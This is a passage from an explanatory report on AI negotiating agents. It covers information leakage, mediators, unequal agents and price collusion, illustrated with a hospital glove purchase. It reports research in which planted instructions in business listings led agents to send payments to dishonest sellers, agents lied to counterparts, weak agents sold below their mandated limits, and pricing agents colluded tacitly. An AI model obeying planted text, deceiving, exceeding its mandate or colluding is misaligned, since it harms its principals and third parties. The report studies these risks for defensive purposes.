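To measure the harm from disclosing a limit, Liu used a scripted counterparty that offers exactly the disclosed limit and makes no further concessions. A careful rule-based agent captured 70 per cent of the available surplus against it. After Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, the same agent captured nothing. This result is a worst case, because the script always exploits a disclosed limit, while the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* often did not.

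More capable models leak less of their principal's private information, but they still leak some. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had a second model read each reply and try to reconstruct the principal's private facts, then weighted those facts by how much harm they could do. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3 per cent, GPT-5.5 19.3 per cent and the small Qwen3-4B 57.7 per cent.

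Telling an agent to keep information private helps only a little. In *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4 leaked 61.4 per cent of private information in group negotiations when secrecy was only implied in its instructions, and 56.0 per cent when it was explicitly required. In the *Loyal Agents* tests, a prompt about loyalty reduced GPT-5.5's leakage to 16.3 per cent but slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's.

Training worked better. The researchers rewarded small models for making progress on the task and penalised them for whatever the second model could reconstruct. Leakage from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 37.0 to 5.6 per cent, while its usefulness rose slightly. False or misleading statements were about as rare after training as before. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when an agent made a reasonable request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, the hospital group's agent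 might ask for delivery within 10 days "because our stockroom is nearly empty".

Sometimes the software around an agent causes the leak. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports leak rates that varied widely and were partly caused by the test's own code, which gave agents unintended access to private information. After the researchers corrected the code, the rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 69 per cent to zero. Some models then reached fewer agreements, so the leaks had probably been helping them find deals. A company that runs its own agent needs to check that private notes do not appear in outgoing messages.

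Even an agent that never mentions its limit can reveal it through its offers. Suppose the manufacturer knows the deadline and sees the group's linear agent raise its offer from 35 euros to 42.50 by the halfway point. The manufacturer can extend the line to the deadline and infer a limit of 50 euros.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations with a similar concession rule and trained three programs to infer the buyer's limit. Their estimates were within 5 per cent of the true limit, measured against the range of possible limits, in 82 to 83 per cent of cases. Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, reduced that share to between 33 and 40 per cent.

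Adding noise to the offers cut the share of talks that ended in agreement from 97.0 to 90.4 per cent and made talks take about 1.4 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0 to 90.8 per cent of the buyer's limit, which Rani counts as a small improvement, although a buyer would rather pay less. The programs in the main test had learned only from offers without noise, so an opponent familiar with noisy offers might do better.

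### Mediators and private computation

Companies can also change who receives the information.

| Remedy | What the other side learns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse signal | A ranking of priorities, or whether any deal is possible | A reason to believe the signal |
| Trusted mediator | The mediator's proposal | A third party that keeps secrets, and honest answers from both sides |
| Private computation | The result of an agreed formula | Matching software, data and definitions on both sides |

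A coarse signal is the easiest to arrange. The group's agent can say that fast delivery matters more to it than late payment without giving a figure for either. It could exaggerate, since the manufacturer cannot check the claim. A signal about whether the two limits overlap is harder to arrange because a person or program has to see both.

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator on 30 of their trade markets with four models. A third copy of the model proposed a swap to maximise the total gain, and each side privately accepted or refused. The total gain was close to the maximum when the mediator had each side's exact values. When it had only rankings or less, the agents did better by talking directly.

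In practice, the mediator would have to ask both sides for those values, and each would have a reason to misstate them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers confidential reports to a broker, so even a mediator that kept every report secret could not guarantee every profitable trade.

Bringing in the mediator after the deal may help. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985 that two sides who have already agreed should let a third party look for a better deal, and keep the first unless both prefer the new one. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried this with people who negotiated the sale of a web domain. After each deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a replacement. Both sides accepted it in 87 per cent of pairs. These pairs also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points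 higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without a mediator.

Candour is safer once the price is settled. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline has to hide it, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterwards the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price, and both may turn out to want a quick handover. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended that location before the auction, but 94 per cent of winners did afterwards.

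The accepted proposals mostly added new terms and rarely changed the price, which may be why people trusted the process. A glove deal at 40 euros with payment in 90 days would be harder to improve, because the manufacturer has to lower the price in return for early payment. The group could tell the mediator that paying early costs it 2.50 euros a case when it really costs 1, and so get a larger discount. The two companies may also negotiate again next year, and the manufacturer could then use anything it has learned against the group. A mediator that steps in only after a deal is reached also cannot help when talks fail.

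Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a mediator. Two computers exchange encrypted or scrambled data and calculate an agreed formula without either seeing the other's input. If the hospital group enters a limit of 50 and the manufacturer enters 30, the program outputs the halfway price, 40. If the limits don't overlap, it outputs no deal.

However, the result can give away the inputs. If the program announces 40 euros, the group, whose own limit was 50, can work out that the manufacturer's was 30. A program that answers only yes or no reveals less, but an agent allowed to run it repeatedly with invented limits could halve the range of possible values for the other side's limit each time. An agent that started with a range of 20 to 60 euros would know the limit to within 63 cents after six answers.

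The mathematics also does nothing to make the inputs honest. A group that would bid 43.33 euros in a sealed envelope has the same reason to enter 43.33 in the program. The program also cannot detect that one company's price is for a case of 10 boxes and the other's is for a case of 8.

A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one side prove a statement about a hidden number. The hospital group's agent could use it to prove that an offer is within its mandate without revealing its limit. As Rani points out, the other side can still see the pattern of offers. Secure computation protects only a fixed calculation, so an agent that has encrypted its limit can still mention it in the next message. The hospital group can reduce that risk by keeping the 50-euro limit out of the language model's instructions. Separate software would store the limit and indicate only whether the model may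 make or accept a particular offer.

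## Stronger agents, weaker agents and manipulation

Even if separate software keeps the 50-euro limit secret, the hospital group can still get a bad price. Suppose its agent pays 48 euros a case when a better one would have paid 40. The agent may have opened too high and conceded too fast, or the manufacturer's agent may have manipulated it with a false story about a rival buyer or with text that the model wrongly treated as an instruction. A more capable model should bargain better, but it will not necessarily be harder to manipulate, so a buyer needs evidence of both bargaining skill and resistance to manipulation.

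### Project Deal

The clearest evidence on unequal agents comes from Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran among its own staff in December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 employees in San Francisco a budget of 100 dollars each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

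Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which after they filled in a survey. Its agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

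This design let Anthropic compare the same item's sale price under different agents. A broken folding bike sold for 38 dollars when Haiku represented the seller and 65 dollars when Opus did, to the same buyer. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about 20 dollars. By these estimates, an item would sell for about 5 dollars more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with the models swapped. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

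If the model made no difference, chance would produce price gaps this large only about 3 per cent of the time for sellers and 1.5 per cent for buyers. However, the comparison covers only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding promising trades. If so, the price gaps overstate its bargaining skill. The distinction matters little to someone selling a bike, who benefits from a higher price whether it comes from a keener buyer or from harder bargaining.

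The participants hardly noticed the gap. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 while deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had traded and 11 what Haiku had traded when they saw both results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a real preference, and few people would spot a loss of two dollars on a second-hand item with no standard price. A hospital group that buys gloves every year can at least compare this year's price with last year's.

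Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect. Sellers with aggressive agents got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to about a dollar, which could be due to chance. Buyers with aggressive agents paid no less than other buyers. Project Swap later found a similarly small effect.

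The participants had volunteered, worked for the company that makes both models, and were trading with colleagues. One asked for a gentle approach to avoid looking like a haggler. A commercial market with more money at stake could produce larger gaps, or smaller ones if companies set tighter mandates. Price also doesn't show whether a purchase was worthwhile. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

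### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, compared five models from three developers in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The paper dates from April and its models from 2025, though Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) presented the analysis as new in December. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A price that would suit both sides existed for 400 of the listings but not for the other 200.

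The seller posted an opening price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. They made binding offers through a fixed command and sent any arguments in separate messages, so the researchers never had to guess whether a sentence was an offer. The table shows each model's share of the surplus, averaged over all five opponents, for listings where a deal was possible. Failed talks count as zero in the "all talks" columns.

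| Model | Buyer, deals only | Buyer, all talks | Seller, deals only | Seller, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Sellers mostly did better than buyers, which the researchers attributed to sellers naming the first price. OpenAI's o3 used this advantage the most, opening as a seller at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions to close the deal. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

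Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer, giving up about two-thirds of the distance between its last offer and its limit in each round. It still failed to reach a deal in 13.6 per cent of the talks where one was possible, more than any other buyer. In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents did better overall. The two results need not conflict, because an agent can be friendly without giving way on price.

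When o3 was the seller, the buyer kept 11.6 per cent of the surplus if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.3 per cent if it was a second copy of o3. If the surplus were split the same way in the glove purchase, the hospital group would pay 47.68 euros a case with the weaker agent and 43.54 with the stronger one, a difference of 4,140 euros on the order.

The 200 listings with no possible deal tested whether agents would walk away. Sellers facing o3 sold below their own limits in 5 per cent of these talks, compared with 0.4 per cent or less against any other buyer. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 per cent of its talks with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, although both were instructed never to sell below their limits and to check each price before deciding. When the seller was also o3, it never sold below its limit. Bergemann and colleagues attribute these losses to pressure from a stronger opponent,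 so hard bargaining alone can apparently make a weak agent exceed its mandate.

### Concessions for nothing

An agent can also bargain badly while understanding the other side well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce's research arm had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the researchers repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1. In some talks, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

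Sellers in these tests who knew that a buyer badly wanted the luxury interior tended to concede it when they should have charged for it. When only the seller had the list of the other side's preferences, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it. The final price followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

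A manufacturer's agent with this habit might learn that the hospital group needs gloves within 10 days and promise fast delivery without asking for anything in return, though the group would have paid 4 euros a case for it. Written trade plans do not seem to prevent this. When the researchers made both agents name something to concede and something to demand before each offer, the deals became no more efficient.

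In *When Agents Meet*, Salesforce's own summary, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress that failed deals rose from 13 to 22 per cent when sellers knew the buyers' priorities. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only 100 talks. When the researchers repeated the uninformed set-up in a second experiment, 5 per cent of talks failed instead of 13, a difference about as large as the rise itself. The buyers' gain is too large to dismiss in this way.

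### Persuasion, pressure and lies

Salesforce researchers also studied how agents change one another's opinions, working with the University of California, Los Angeles. In the 4,400 simulations of *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), groups of 18 to 42 agents read and answered each other's posts about a policy statement for ten rounds. One agent was assigned to argue for the statement, and in half the runs another argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's opinion from the probabilities its model gave to seven possible answers.

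With a single persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of the agents in the sparser networks moved noticeably towards its view. When a rival argued the opposite case, agents ended up much closer to the opinion their model gave without any discussion. If purchases work the same way, the hospital group should hear from several manufacturers' agents before its own agent chooses a manufacturer.

Agents not assigned to persuade anyone also passed arguments on. In the runs with two persuaders, relayed posts against the statement were associated with small shifts in their readers' opinions on all four models tested. Over a whole run, the effect was roughly a tenth as large as that of posts read directly. A manufacturer's sales pitch could likewise reach the agent that approves the hospital group's orders through a summary from the agent that collects quotations.

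Venkit and colleagues write in a blog post that a single persuader shifted entire networks and that influence "cascades automatically". The underlying paper makes a more cautious claim and reports that, with one persuader, the number of posts an agent had seen, direct or relayed, barely predicted how far its opinion moved. The blog post also reports that agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2 per cent of messages, but that figure covers only outright reversals, and agents softened an earlier position in a further 12.4 per cent. A hospital group that reads its agents' messages would therefore miss many shifts, though not nearly all of them. The simulations also used older models and dealt with political opinions, so no agent had money to lose or a price limit to respect.

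Agents may be easier to persuade with pictures than with text alone. In another Salesforce test, a seller's agent tried to move a buyer's agent away from its first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Across 450 scenarios and six models, Venkit and colleagues found that images made sales pitches about 17 per cent more effective than text alone. They conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to visual manipulation, but the result they describe shows only that larger models are vulnerable too.

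Using tone to pressure the other side has mixed results. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), sellers conceded about three times as steeply to angry buyer agents as to happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* cites an earlier experiment in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20 per cent.

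An agent can also deceive its counterpart without gaining from it. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues recorded, a seller's agent with a cost of 22.4 lied about that cost, and the buyer's agent accepted the lie as fact in its private reasoning. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each offer would have given the seller a profit, but the seller rejected them all and both sides left with nothing. Dishonest agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* did not get better deals either.

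### Microsoft's simulated market

Planted instructions, like Inject+Voss's fake command in the MIT competition, can also appear in a catalogue or a company description. A language model processes its mandate and the counterparty's words as the same kind of text, so it may treat a sentence from the manufacturer as an order from the hospital group.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested this alongside more familiar sales tricks in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor and dealt with the businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers, spread fear about competitors or planted instructions for the customer's agent.

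Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the most forceful planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Planted instructions often led these three models to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and false awards and popularity claims also worked on the two small models.

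Two of the models that mostly resisted these tricks did poorly in the Yale tournament. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer there, and GPT-4.1 was the seller that o3 most often pushed below its limit. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company cannot infer an agent's bargaining skill from its resistance to tricks, or the reverse.

Customers' agents also favoured the first proposal they received, a weakness that even honest businesses could exploit. Depending on the model and the market, the agents chose the first proposal between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest gap they mention was for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet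 4.5, which resisted the tricks best, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

An agent that accepts the first offer can miss a better one. Suppose the hospital group asks five manufacturers for a quotation, and one replies within a second at 46 euros a case while another takes a minute to offer 41. An agent that accepts at once overpays by 5,000 euros on the order. The group can easily prevent this by setting a closing time for bids, as in the contract net protocol of 1980, and having software block any acceptance before bidding closes.

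Agents also did worse when they had more choice. When they received 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this was not its best performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the three best matches were already picked out for them. All of these models are more than a year old, and nobody has published a repeat of the full experiment with models from late 2026.

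### Will unequal agents widen inequality?

If better agents get better prices, people and companies that can afford them may pull further ahead. The participants' ratings in Project Deal add to this worry, because people who do not notice a loss will not switch to a better agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that agents can also negotiate far more often than people. By analogy with high-speed stock trading, they expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which small advantages recur in a huge number of deals.

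One reply is that the losses from using a weaker agent are small compared with the effort saved. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents negotiated the prices of real consumer products. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. On a glove order of 40,000 euros, that is 800 euros. If the agent saved a purchasing manager several days of work, the hospital group could still benefit overall. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

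People who bargain badly, or never bargain, have the most to gain from an agent. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best agents already bargain at least as well as trained MBA students. A clinic that has always paid the list price may do better with a mediocre agent than with none, even if a large hospital group with an excellent agent does better still.

But 2 per cent of the price can be a large share of a company's profit. A supplier with a 5 per cent profit margin loses 40 per cent of its profit if it sells for 2 per cent less. The gaps were also much wider than 2 per cent in Project Deal and the Yale tournament.

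Another reply is that competition will spread good agents. The list prices in the Yale study support this. OpenAI charged the same rate for o3 as for GPT-4.1, although o3 kept 77 per cent of the surplus as a seller and GPT-4.1 only 58. A negotiation with o3 did cost more, because the model writes out long hidden reasoning that OpenAI bills as output. But at 8 dollars per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even 100,000 tokens would have cost only 80 cents, which is too little to make a company that buys thousands of cases of gloves choose the weaker model.

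Smaller models can also learn to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. Agents for small traders are already in use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

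Competition does less to reduce advantages that nobody sells. A manufacturer that supplies 500 hospitals can train its agent on thousands of past negotiations, while a clinic that buys gloves twice a year has almost no records to learn from. When two sides bargain over a fixed surplus, their shares depend on how good each agent is compared with the other, so if both upgrade, the clinic's agent may improve a great deal and still get the same price.

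The evidence so far shows that stronger agents get better prices than weaker ones. Whether this widens inequality depends on who uses which agent, and none of these experiments measured that. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic assigned the models at random. In markets where anyone can buy a strong general model, its price looks like a minor barrier. Private data and specialised training are more likely to give large companies an advantage over their small suppliers and customers.

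### Limits outside the model

The simplest protection is a limit that the model cannot override. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for 900. A few lines of ordinary code would have stopped that purchase. The freight system in *Anchor-and-Resume* goes further by having a program with fixed rules calculate every price, while the language model only words the messages. This prevents a persuasive counterparty from talking the agent into a higher price, but the agent also cannot respond to useful trades that its rules do not cover.

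A safeguard can block a bad deal without producing a good one. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining tests, a buyer's agent accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it. A safeguard cancelled the trade and saved the buyer from losing 13.6. But the seller's cost was only 35, so both sides would have gained from a trade at 38, and neither did.

A hard limit also does not help an agent that bargains badly within it. A weak agent might pay the price of 47.68 euros for gloves, and the software would allow it because the group's limit is 50. A cheaper rival quotation would help more, because the group could then lower the limit. Hidden instructions can also do damage at an ordinary price, for example by sending the order to an unreliable manufacturer. To guard against this, the group needs a list of approved suppliers and a product check that the counterparty's text cannot alter.

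Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people rather than replace them in high-stakes transactions. For the glove order, that could mean the purchasing manager approves any new supplier and sees all the quotations, including those that arrived late. Without the late quotations, the manager could not tell that the agent had simply taken the first one.

### Telling people how good their agent is

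Participants in Project Deal could not tell which model had served them worse, so a published rating might help customers choose an agent. A rating agency could easily test agents by having each one negotiate the same thousand deals, but deciding what to report would be hard. In the Yale tournament, DeepSeek-V3 ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked last as a buyer but came close to GPT-4.1 as a seller. A single score would hide these differences, as well as how easily an agent is swayed by planted instructions or first offers.

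A rating should therefore cover the role the agent will play, how often it breaks its mandate under pressure and how well it resists manipulation. It should also be recent, since a developer can replace the model behind an agent within a day.

The hospital group should know how good its own agent is, but it gains nothing by telling the manufacturer that the agent is weak, because a seller that adapted to its opponent could open higher against an agent with a reputation for conceding quickly. Disclosing the rating only to the agent's principal avoids this problem, but a public ranking of models would recreate it for any company that revealed which model it used.

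### Markets in which skill counts for less

Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the market itself. They call a set of markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy", and they ask how far its problems should be able to spread into the human economy. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

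A separate currency would also allow every user to have the same amount to spend. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal purchasing power. The result counts as fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases, which Dworkin called the envy test.

Suppose two hospitals share an emergency stock of 600 cases of gloves and five early delivery slots, and each gets 100 credits. The auction sets prices of 0.2 credits a case and 16 credits a slot. One hospital is about to run out, so it buys all five slots for 80 credits and 100 cases for 20. The other can wait, so it spends its 100 credits on 500 cases. Each could have afforded what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy the other. Because both get the same number of credits, the richer hospital has no advantage.

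Equal credits do not make the agents equal, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If the second hospital's agent misjudges the auction and spends half its credits on delivery slots it does not need, that hospital will prefer the first hospital's allocation to its own. People who have no agent, or do not want one to act for them, would need some other protection. The scheme suits resources that a common authority hands out, such as computing time or an emergency stock. It would not help a clinic that buys gloves from a manufacturer, because the clinic has to pay in euros.

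For ordinary purchases, a company can choose bargaining rules that make an agent's skill matter less. In an honestly run Vickrey auction, a manufacturer's agent only has to bid the manufacturer's true minimum price. A small manufacturer with a cheap agent that reliably enters that number would bid as well as a large one with the best model available. A hospital group with only one possible supplier still has to haggle, so the quality of its agent will affect the price.

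## Collusion between agents

Manufacturers' agents can raise the price in a Vickrey auction by agreeing on their bids. In the earlier example, the manufacturers' honest bids were 30, 36 and 41 euros a case, and the first won and was paid 36. If the other two agree to bid 49, the first still wins but is paid 49. The group then pays 13,000 euros more for 1,000 cases, and the winner can bid high in return at the next auction.

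Collusion is coordination between agents that should compete or act separately, at the expense of third parties or of their own principals. Sellers' agents can fix prices by sending each other explicit messages. Pricing agents can also reach high prices without any agreement, by tracking and responding to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. The two agents in a negotiation can also strike a deal that suits them but harms their principals. Competition law treats these cases very differently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

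### Why high prices can last

Suppose two manufacturers supply the hospitals of one region, which buy 1,000 cases of gloves a month. Each manufacturer spends 30 euros to make a case and charges either 42 or 48 euros for it. If they charge the same price, they split the market. If one charges less, it sells 900 cases and its rival sells 100, to hospitals that are slow to switch. The table shows a manufacturer's monthly profit.

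| | Rival charges 42 euros | Rival charges 48 euros |
|---|---|---|
| It charges 42 euros | 6,000 euros | 10,800 euros |
| It charges 48 euros | 1,800 euros | 9,000 euros |

If they meet only once, each earns more by charging 42 euros, whatever the other charges. Both therefore charge 42 euros and earn 6,000 euros each, although each would earn 9,000 if both charged the higher price.

If they meet every month, each can punish the other for cutting its price. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a manufacturer charges 48 euros until somebody charges less, and 42 euros for ever after that. Let *d* be the discount factor for a month's delay. Keeping the price at 48 is worth 9,000/(1 − *d*) in total. Cutting it brings in 10,800 euros this month and 6,000 in every later month, which is worth 10,800 + 6,000*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the high price is at least as good if:

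*d* ≥ (10,800 − 9,000)/(10,800 − 6,000) = 0.375

In general, the threshold is the extra profit from a price cut divided by the difference between the price-cutter's profit and the competitive profit. A company that values next month's money at 0.99 of this month's is far above the 0.375 threshold. More sellers make high prices harder to sustain. With five manufacturers, each would earn 3,600 euros at the high price and 2,400 at the low one. If a lone price-cutter could still sell 900 cases, the threshold would rise to 0.86.

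Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same strategy to show how differences between sellers weaken collusion. Whether collusion holds depends on the less patient seller, since a manufacturer that urgently needs cash will take the 10,800 euros now. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices also cannot tell when to punish a cut. This second obstacle is probably more important for gloves. If hospitals negotiate their prices privately, a manufacturer can give one of them a secret discount and its rival may not notice for months. Such discounts are easier to spot in public tenders, because public hospitals in the EU have to publish the results of larger tenders.

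The theory shows that both high and low prices can last. Two manufacturers that always charge 42 euros also have no reason to change. Researchers therefore have to run the agents to find out which prices they reach.

The usual measure of the result compares profits with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The monopoly profit is what each seller would earn if a single owner set all the prices to maximise total profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If the monopoly price is 48 euros and each manufacturer averages 7,500 euros a month in profit, the index is 0.5. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that a negative score is ambiguous, because profits also fall when sellers charge so much that customers stop buying. A high score does not prove that the sellers punish price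 cuts, because they may not have discovered that a lower price would earn them more.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment with pricing software in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn given the most recent prices. With two sellers, profits usually ended between 0.7 and 0.9 on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The programs responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

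That result had practical limits. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a competitor could exploit them. Other researchers argued that some high prices came from programs that had experimented too little, not from a threat of punishment. The choice of algorithm also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price.

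Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer. The agents could not send messages.

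The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher profits, close to those of a monopoly.

One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound completed runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered the next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. The notes therefore influence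 prices, but a single note has only a modest effect.

Newer models still show this behaviour. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 0.43.

The effect of wording varies by model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same two sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and calculated the index from prices instead of profits. In the baseline runs for testing remedies, the first version scored 0.57 and the second −0.17, slightly below the competitive level. A seller could move from clearly high prices to competitive ones by changing a sentence or two of the instructions.

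Companies may also make their agents more collusive without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used software to rewrite agents' instructions repeatedly for higher profit. The agents' prices became more stable, and their collusive behaviour carried over to new markets. A company that improves its instructions this way might see only that its profits have risen.

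### Markets with different agents

Real competitors may use different models, and tacit collusion could be harder between agents that respond differently. Lee tested this with four sellers running on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly gain, but customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reduce collusion overall. Mixed markets with Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model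 market.

Gemini also earned the least of the three models that colluded. The others charged slightly less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A regulator that punished whichever company first raised its price could therefore fine the one that gained least from the collusion.

Keppo and colleagues found that other differences matter more. In their main experiments with DeepSeek models, two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared mainly about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly changed the increase. With more sellers, it rose to 36 per cent for three agents, then fell to 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. These figures come from only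 ten runs per condition. GPT-5-mini, tested in five runs per condition, was less affected by such differences and still charged 36 to 42 per cent more than the competitive price when patience or information was unequal.

How a company connects its model to the market can also determine whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round. Agents that received a summary of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

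### What agents do with a chat channel

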